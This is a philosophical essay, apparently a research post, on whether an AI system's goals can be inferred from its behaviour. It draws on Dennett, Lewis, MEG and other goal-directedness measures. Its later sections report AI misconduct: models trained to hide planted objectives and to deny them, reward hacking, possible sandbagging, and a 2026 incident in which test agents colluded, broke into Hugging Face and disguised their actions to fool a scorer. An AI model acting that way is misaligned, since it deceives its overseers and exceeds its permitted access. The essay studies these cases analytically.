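Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used a picture of 900 dots to explain more precisely what the Martians miss. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, but a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, while describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. As more dots change colour, the list of exceptions grows, until describing the stripes saves nothing. Having the full table doesn't make a network's goals any less real, just as the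 stripes are still real when every dot is listed.

Someone could try to cheat by calling the picture "F" and sending only that letter. Dennett answered that a general system would need a name for every possible picture, and the longest names would take 900 bits. The same reply works against the theory that an agent wants only to do exactly what it does, because we would have to write out the agent's table to say which agent we mean.

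A large language model's table easily passes Dennett's test for containing a pattern, because the model's weights are a far shorter description than the table they generate. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights. But a list of weights doesn't include any goals. Neither does the description "it usually writes grammatical English", which also captures a real pattern. The test can show that a description captures a pattern in the table, but not that the pattern is a goal.

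It also allows for more than one answer. Dennett imagined two observers who find different patterns in the same data. Each dismisses as noise some of what the other counts as pattern, yet both predict well enough to make money by betting. He thought that two accounts of a person's beliefs could differ in the same way, and that no deeper fact would make one of them correct. The observer would choose between them on practical grounds.

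The corridor agent fits this description closely. "It goes towards the coin" and "it goes right" each describe its behaviour with 25% noise. Someone guarding the coins might find the coin description more useful, while someone guarding the right-hand end might prefer the other. On Dennett's view, both could be right.

### Lewis and Williams on interpretation

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, and he expected a single answer. The facts include the state of Karl's brain, so Lewis started with more than an input-output table. He proposed several constraints on a correct interpretation. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. Another, which Lewis called the principle of charity, is that they should be the ones Karl ought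 to have, roughly the ones we would have had with his evidence and upbringing.

The first constraint doesn't decide between the two main accounts of the corridor agent, because the agent makes no mistakes under either. In the first account, the agent wants the coin, can detect it only in cell 2, and thinks all four positions are equally likely. When it detects nothing, going right is the best choice, because the coin is in that direction two times out of three. In the second, the agent likes the right-hand end but would rather have a coin that is only one step away, so it makes sense to go left when the coin is in cell 2 and right otherwise.

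Charity might favour the first account, because people care more about coins than about the ends of corridors, but this assumes that the agent is like us. Dennett's similar rule is to begin by attributing basic desires such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, and to attribute a strange or harmful desire only if there is a special explanation for it. This is sensible when we are interpreting our neighbours, but whether an AI system wants to survive is one of the things we would like to find out, so we can't assume that it does.

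Charity could also make us miss a bad goal. If the refund network sometimes refused honest customers from one town, a charitable interpreter might attribute this to error rather than hostility. A defender of charity could reply that a complete table would show whether claims naming that town were consistently refused, across thousands of claims that differed in other ways. If they were, hostility might be the better explanation. But the interpreter would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to outweigh the presumption of good intentions.

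Lewis later added a preference for natural properties. "Green" is a more natural property than Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. For the same reason, we should prefer "wants the coin" to "wants the coin unless it is in cell 1". This preference rules out many contrived goals, but it doesn't help us choose between the coin and the right-hand end, which are both ordinary things to want. It could also give the wrong answer if an engineer had built an agent with a contrived goal.

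J. Robert G. Williams develops Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most reasonable. On this view, a reasonable agent must respond well to evidence and reasons, in addition to being consistent. This helps to explain the preference for natural properties. Someone who has seen many green emeralds would be unreasonable to expect the next one to be grue, so we shouldn't interpret people as thinking in terms of grue if we can avoid it.

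Williams relies on more than behaviour, though. He starts with what an agent perceives and what it is trying to do with its body, and explains both by the functions of its internal states. Interpreting a network this way would require knowing about its mechanism and perhaps its training, as well as its input-output table.

Lewis accepted that there could be ties between interpretations that each satisfied the constraints imperfectly. But he said that if shown two perfect interpretations that really disagreed about Karl, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints, whereas Dennett would have accepted both interpretations. Lewis presented his view as a statement of faith rather than an argument.

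### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by saying which outputs follow which inputs, and an agent by saying what it is trying to achieve. They then work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description. If the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is

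P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the weighted average of the probabilities that descriptions of agents give to the observed outputs, and M_device is the same average for descriptions of devices. In the ideal version, a description n bits long has a weight of 2^−n, so shorter descriptions count for more.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. Saying that it wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of weights.

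Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They treated the object as either an agent whose goal was one of the balloons or a device whose next move depended on its last move and on what was in front of it. When the object circled for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

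In another test, the object headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured an agent if agents could change their goals. If agents had to keep the same goal, the same path was much more likely to come from a device. So the result depended on which kinds of agent Orseau and colleagues had included, and it would still depend on that with a complete table.

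The choice of weights is also a problem. If a device can be any program, one possible device calculates the best way to reach the magenta balloon and then takes it. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however much behaviour we observe. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute their outputs. But the calculation doesn't penalise agents for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising agents too, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

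Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition that takes account of computation in a different way. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ for which every policy π' that does at least as well satisfies

C(π') ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

C measures complexity. It combines the length of a program with the memory it needs and the logarithm of the time it takes, so searching through 2^20 possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing 20 bits. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs are from a general-purpose starting point. A goal therefore meets the definition if it is much harder to achieve than to state. Winning at chess qualifies easily because the rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a lot of stored knowledge or a lot of searching.

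This excludes Rohin Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, where g is about zero because the function is as complicated as the robot's policy. Looking only for policies with short descriptions wouldn't be enough. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables can't be compressed, whereas a policy produced by reinforcement learning can be described by the training algorithm and the procedure that supplies the rewards. But "always press the same button" has an even shorter description, and it needn't involve a goal.

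The corridor agent also gets a score of about zero, because listing its four moves is as easy as stating a goal for it. Kosoy's definition is more informative about systems that do difficult things. She conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough, any two goals that explain it must nearly agree, meaning that the best policy for one would do almost as well by the other. She later thought that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, although another version might be true.

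One reader objected that two different utility functions could still have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that she was not necessarily trying to recover the exact utility function. An assistant that wants to help someone may only need to find out how to serve that person's goals. This answer works well for an assistant, but less well for a developer who wants to know how a network will behave after a modification that gives the two utility functions different best policies.

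### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it has a particular goal. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it:

1. Choose which actions to explain and a utility function U that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of success that a policy could have at this goal, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from an expert to someone acting at random, without assuming anything else about how the system behaves.
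3. Take the policy that best predicts the system's actions, and subtract the score of someone who guesses at random.

If the system makes one choice from n actions, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where π_β chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β times its expected utility. A larger β means a more competent agent. E is the average over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes in them.

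Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

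Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. Reversing the sign of the utility doesn't change it either, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of obtaining it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give this mouse a negative score instead. We could then tell whether it likes or dislikes cheese, but only if we assume that an agent usually does better than chance at getting what it wants. This is a weak version of the kind of assumption that Armstrong says we can't derive from behaviour.

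The goal that predicts best isn't always the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for an agent that starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal at the top right without falling off a cliff. In some versions, several squares counted as the goal. The agent went to the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares could predict its route better than the one used to calculate the policy. Anyone who took the better predictor as the goal would have missed that the other squares counted too. Table rows in which the agent started nearer to those other squares could have corrected this mistake.

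### Scoring the corridor agent

Suppose the corridor agent makes only one move and that all four positions of the coin are equally likely. "It wants the coin" gives the right prediction in three rows out of four, so the best version of this hypothesis predicts that the agent will go towards the coin with a probability of 0.75. Its score per row is 0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25 + log 2, or 0.13 nats. "It wants to go right" is wrong about a different row but gets the same score:

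| Proposed goal | Rows it predicts | Total for four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2, 4 and 5 | 0.52 nats |
| Right | 1, 4 and 5 | 0.52 nats |
| Coin, unless it is in cell 1 | All four | 2.77 nats |
| Right, unless the coin is in cell 2 | All four | 2.77 nats |

Adding the exception improves the score by 2.25 nats, or about 3.2 bits. This is how much information it takes to specify the four moves to someone who knows only that the agent goes towards the coin three times out of four. Someone who also knows the exception can work out the moves without being told. A simplicity rule would therefore accept the exception only if stating it took less than about 3.2 bits.

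It takes two bits to pick out one row from four, plus the bits needed to say that there is an exception. If saying so takes one bit, the total is three and we should accept the exception, but if it takes two, the total is four and we should reject it. Nothing about the agent determines which code to use. And if we accept the exception for "coin", we should also accept the one for "right", which is just as long and makes the same improvement, so the two goals are still tied.

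We could break the tie by changing what the goal can be about. If we consider only whether the agent gets closer to the coin, we can't express the goal of going right. If we consider only which cell the agent ends up in, we can't express the goal of reaching the coin. And if goals can be about the agent's own moves in each situation, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on this choice, and say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. But the table contains only text, so we need to know what the outputs are connected to before we can use the measure properly.

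The scores also depend on how often each row comes up, which the table doesn't show. They assume that all four rows are equally likely. Suppose instead that the coin is in cell 2 half the time and in each of the other cells a sixth of the time. "Coin" is then correct five times out of six and scores 0.24 nats per move, while "right" is correct half the time and scores zero. If the coin is in cell 1 half the time instead, the scores are reversed.

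For a language model, giving every row the same weight would make the score depend almost entirely on gibberish inputs. Weighting each row by how often people type its input would avoid this, but a rare phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour would then hardly affect the score.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar case in a real network. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a useless key. The model made the best possible move about 97% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its mistakes took it towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

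"It wants to reach the goal square" therefore predicts nearly everything the model did, and adding a slight attraction to keys would probably predict a little more. We can use a measure like MEG to judge whether the improvement is worth the extra complexity, but not whether the model has a weak desire for keys or whether keys distract it from what it wants. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which is natural because they had told the model to reach the goal square.

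### Objections to measuring goal-directedness

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise MEG using variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting it. They argue that we therefore can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero whenever a system can't affect the utility in question. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score here, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed.

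But MEG measures how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random, so a score of zero means only that the grid without cheese provides no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't imply that there is no goal. Someone with the mouse's complete table could look at the rows with cheese.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. They are right, but each setup specifies a different goal, and the measure gives a definite answer for each. If only ending up in the black hole matters, every policy has the same utility and MEG is zero. If it also matters how soon the mouse gets there, some routes are better than others and MEG can be positive.

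A mouse might also fail to get the cheese because it lacks the ability. Everitt and colleagues try to allow for this by first testing what a system can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could have done with those abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard think this could help in theory. But it works only if the system tries its best in the first tests. If it hid an ability, we would later mistake its unwillingness to use that ability for a lack of skill.

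Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry? Would it be satisfied if it legally owned the cheese but couldn't eat it until tomorrow? It is generally hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a wide margin may play many matches the same way.

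A complete table would answer many of these questions, because it would include the mouse's responses to cream cheese, to protein without cheese and to cheese it can have only tomorrow. For a language model, the table would also include its answers to direct questions about what it wants, but those answers could make its goals seem more precise than they are. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer may well name a number, and may even feel committed to it, without having wanted any particular number before being asked.

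Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and they interpret Dennett as allowing several equally valid accounts of what a system wants. That fits what he says about ties, but he also calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". The two claims are compatible because we choose which goals to compare, what they can be about and how much weight to give each row. Once we have chosen, it is a fact that "coin" and "right" each score 0.52 nats, whichever one we prefer.

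A measurement can be objective in this sense and still be useless. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. It has an exact location, but nobody has any reason to care where it is. Centres of gravity are just as abstract, but we take them seriously because they help us predict how things will move. Similarly, a goal would deserve to be taken seriously if it helped us predict what a system would do in cases we had not used to choose the goal. If we had used every row of a complete table to choose it, we would have no rows left to test it on, but we could still test it by modifying the system.

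Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They concluded that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for this method to work. But this is only weak evidence about what we could learn from studying a single network in detail. The researchers who studied the Othello network succeeded by reading its activations, rather than comparing the weights of many networks.

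### Goals that agree in every row

"Coin, unless it is in cell 1" and "right, unless the coin is in cell 2" require the same move in every row of the corridor table, so they are coextensive goals. No measure of fit can separate them, because such a measure compares the move each goal requires in each row with the move listed in the table, then combines the results. The two goals therefore get the same score, however much weight we give to each row.

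A rule that considers something other than fit might still prefer one description. For example, the hospital network could make the same choices whether it wanted a healthy patient or a history indicating one. The second goal takes longer to state because it mentions both a healthy patient and a history, so a simplicity rule would favour the first. But we need to know whether we would learn something about the network by applying the rule or just choose a convenient way to talk about it.

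David Chalmers suggests testing whether a disagreement is only about words by giving up the disputed word and seeing whether we still disagree. Suppose two engineers disagree about what the corridor agent wants, and we ask them not to use the words "want" and "goal". One might say that with a longer-range sensor the agent would go left when the coin was in cell 1, and the other that it would still go right. This is a real disagreement, and they can settle it by replacing the sensor.

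The agent's moves before and after the change would make eight rows in total. If the agent now went left, the goal "coin" would match seven of them and "right" would match five, which would break the tie. If it still went right, each goal would match six and the tie would remain, but the first engineer could no longer say that the agent had missed the coin in cell 1 because its sensor was too weak.

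In other cases, there may be nothing left to disagree about. A machine that picks out triangles with three equal sides will pick out the same ones as a machine that looks for three equal angles, because a flat triangle with either property also has the other. The machines might use different instruments, and a bent ruler would affect only one of them. But if two engineers agreed about the instruments and what each machine would do if its instruments failed, it is hard to see what else they could learn by asking whether a machine wanted equal sides or equal angles.

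The hospital network is less straightforward. Suppose the patient is ill but nothing in the network's history suggests it. One engineer says the network has failed to get what it wanted, and the other says it has succeeded. If we ask them not to talk about wanting, failing or succeeding, they might agree about everything else, including the illness, the mechanism and what the network would do if given a new sensor. They would then have no practical reason to care who was right about its goal, because the hospital wants the patient to be healthy either way and already knows that something has gone wrong.

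But we do care about this kind of difference with people. If a man wants his friends to like him, and they despise him but hide it perfectly for his whole life, most of us would say he didn't get what he wanted. We wouldn't say he wanted only evidence that they liked him, even if that desire would have led him to make all the same choices. If an AI system had interests that mattered morally, it might similarly matter whether its desires were satisfied, even if this had no effect on its behaviour. Anyone who thinks so can't treat the two accounts of the hospital network as different ways of saying the same thing.

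Some philosophers would avoid the question by denying that desires exist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of a view on which, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't do without talking about them. John McCarthy took a milder position in his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought concepts like belief make sense only as part of approximate theories, and that we ruin them by demanding a definition that works in every conceivable situation. If he was right, there may be no answer to which of two coextensive goals a network has, but we could still say that a network that rejects every forged receipt, however the customer words the claim, isn't trying to help people cheat the shop.

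## Experiments and incident records: what more behavioural data has settled

Nobody has a complete table for a language model, but every new test adds rows, and we can check which disputes about goals those rows settle. In an early example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

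The new levels ruled out the theory that the agents wanted the coin and were good at getting it, even though that theory had fitted every training level. Other theories were still possible, such as that the agents wanted to go right or to reach the wall at the end, but further levels could distinguish between those too.

### Ability and motivation

The CoinRun agents still got past the obstacles, so a lack of skill was a poor explanation for missing the coin. It is often harder to tell whether a system failed because it couldn't do something or because it didn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured each model's abilities first and then calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully.

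The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

In one task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model simply to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks it thought were tallest. The model's goal-directedness was

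(R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R is the average height of the model's own towers, R_random is the average for blocks picked at random, and R_able is the average for the simulated builder. If these were 17, 15 and 18 cm, the model would score 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1, as long as its towers are as good as its measuring allows.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the scores are for models that are now old.

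Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when told what to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. An ordinary performance test would not have shown this difference.

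The score depends on assuming that the model's goal is the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. In that case, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing two goals competently rather than one goal half-heartedly.

Caring little about the tower and caring a lot about saving effort are, to some extent, the same thing. Suppose a model chooses how many readings to take by maximising w × (height of the tower) − c × (number of readings). Only the ratio of w to c affects its choices, so lowering w has the same effect as raising c. But more rows of the table would show whether the model saves effort only when building towers or in everything it does. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores partly reflect something general about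 each model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed. A prompt that offered unlimited time, or set a stated penalty for each measurement, could show more precisely what the model was giving up height for.

The method also depends on the models doing their best in the first tests, so Everitt and colleagues had to assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones.

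### Mistaken beliefs about the goal

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. When the corridor agent turned away from the coin in cell 1, perhaps it wanted the coin but couldn't see it. Arghal and colleagues, whose grids with useless keys came up earlier, looked inside the model for evidence of such mistakes.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B tried to reach a goal square in 300 random grids, which ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes. The model saw each grid as text, moved one square at a time, and made ten attempts at each grid. It chose an optimal move every time on the open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

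Arghal and colleagues also reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the starting square with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. These results are strong evidence against a goal such as "go right", which was a serious possibility for the CoinRun agents.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe to predict from its activations whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe was correct about 70% of the time overall and placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. For every move, the researchers then compared the best choice on the real grid with the best choice on the decoded map.

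On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. This kind of evidence, which bears on the model's beliefs separately from its behaviour, was missing for the corridor agent.

There are reasons to be cautious about the figure. The model had only four moves to choose from, and often more than one of them leads towards the goal, so some of the matches must be coincidences. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less accurately overall than the real grid did, getting 82.5% right compared with about 87%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps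 did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe found. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once. The evidence that the map guides behaviour is therefore weaker than for the Othello network.

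A second kind of decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. With activations from just after the model finished reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence that the model represents a route in advance, although most of the longer predictions were wrong.

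This design still assumes the model's goal. A move counts as right on the decoded map if it is on a shortest route to the goal square, so the 57.9% is evidence about the model's mistakes only if the model wants to reach that square. The same calculation could test another goal, such as collecting the key, by treating the key's position on the map as the destination. If one destination explained many more of the model's errors than the other, that would be a reason to prefer it, much as measures like maximum entropy goal-directedness give a higher score to goals that better predict behaviour.

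### Searching for a planted objective

In both these studies, the researchers told the model what to aim for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams, with different levels of access to the model, to identify the objective. It was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system rather than doing what its designers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

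Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they knew what they had trained the model to do. They couldn't have checked them against the model's behaviour, because the teams had to work out how to interpret that behaviour. But a training record shows only what developers tried to teach, and for the CoinRun agents that would probably have been the wrong answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the contest repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which produced 56 models.

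The investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them matched the behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues had planted. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. They also tried giving it various extra tools:

| What the investigator could do besides chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| See how the model continues many different passages of plain text | 58.0% |
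| See what the model writes when asked for the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| See how the model continues many answers that someone else has started | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, so everything they reveal is already in the complete table, in rows that a tester who only chats with a model doesn't see. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in one model, which gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Investigators who could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. When the model wrote the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and investigators then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the planting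 method.

Looking inside the models helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Letting the model continue answers that someone else had started raised it to 15. Altering the activations to encourage honesty misled the investigator, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

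These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about a network from its table. But most of the correct answers described behaviour, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, so investigators could find them without choosing between goals that explained the same behaviour. The training data didn't always settle that choice either. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one behaviour as secretly wanting the user to become attached to the model, and steering conversations towards this. Conversations that demonstrate the steering could teach a model to want the user's attachment, or just to bring up personal subjects.

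In their discussion of deception, Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test for this kind of difference. Suppose a dog has learned to whine at the door when it wants to play in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second, simpler explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model that wanted its users to become attached should stop asking personal questions of someone who finds them off-putting, while a model with only a habit of asking them might carry on.

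The contest can also penalise a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama had before they trained it, so an investigator might get no credit for finding a real tendency that nobody had planted.

How developers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, investigated this effect with 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no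 reason because it had learned to answer only "yes" or "no".

Wang and colleagues used a gentler method to teach the same rules to fresh copies of the original model. They then tried to recover the rules with several tools, including one that translates activations from the middle of the network into words. This tool's results tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. The planted rule was the same before and after retraining, so a training record that mentioned only the rule would not have been enough to predict how visible it was.

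Researchers planted biases in medical models, including one toward choosing low doses for Asian patients. A model that chose low doses for everyone would appear to have this bias in a test that included only Asian patients, so the researchers compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether they mentioned the feature meant to trigger the bias. Such pairs can show that the patient's race changes the dose. To find out whether the model believes that Asian patients need less of the drug or cares less about their recovery, we would need other rows of the input-output table, such as ones that state how each dose would affect the patient.

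### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

When an AI system does something unexpected outside a designed experiment, researchers have no planted objective to check their answer against. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

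The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* instead described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they wanted to know how to fool it. Cotra told Axios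 (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents went on coordinating after they had found the answers.

More behavioural data therefore did much to settle this dispute. A record of the break-in alone fitted both explanations, but agents that already had the answers would have had little reason to steal them. One of the investigators later wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had started with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident.

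It is less clear why agents helped each other. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk and whose results would reach only the other agents. They might have valued the others' success, been following the agents that had taken charge, or thought their own tasks were already lost and had nothing better to do. Agents that had seen a flag they weren't supposed to see generally expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next.

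In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra describes several cases that point in different directions. One agent had plenty of its budget left but agreed to take the risk, reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. Another had started a series of these experiments but withdrew from one when it estimated that the risk to its own run was more than 10%. A third asked for two more hours to work on its task but gave in when pressed to keep its promise. Its reasoning mentioned fairness, the benefit to many other agents and its own poor chances, so this case fits all three explanations.

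The complete table would include variations on these situations that never arose:

| What the input says | If it wants only its own passing score | If it wants other agents to pass | If it wants to obey the agent in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its task is possible, and another agent with no authority asks it to risk failing to help a hundred others | Refuse | Agree | Ignore the request |
| It is certain to fail, and the agent in charge forbids it to help the others | Has no reason to choose either | Help | Don't help |
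| The scorer checks only the flag | Submit the flag | Tell the others, then submit the flag | Wait for instructions |

An agent could have more than one of these motives. By varying how likely it was to pass and how many others it could help, we could find out how much risk it would accept for each agent helped. The last row would also be the kind of test that Smith and colleagues recommend. An agent falsifying its transcript only to fool the scorer should stop once it was convinced that the scorer didn't read transcripts.

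Wijk and colleagues could not run these tests because they had no access to the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how the behaviour arose in training. They had a very large sample of what the agents did, but Santos-Grueiro's theorem about finite testing still applies to any two explanations whose predictions differ only in situations outside that sample.

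An agent's private reasoning about why it is joining an attack is more direct evidence of its motive than the attack is. But the reasoning is also output, and treating it as sincere requires the kind of assumption about honesty that Armstrong discusses. The transcripts give that assumption some support. Agents disguised actions in at least 96 of them, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. The agents apparently thought the scorer would not read it, so they had less reason to fake it.

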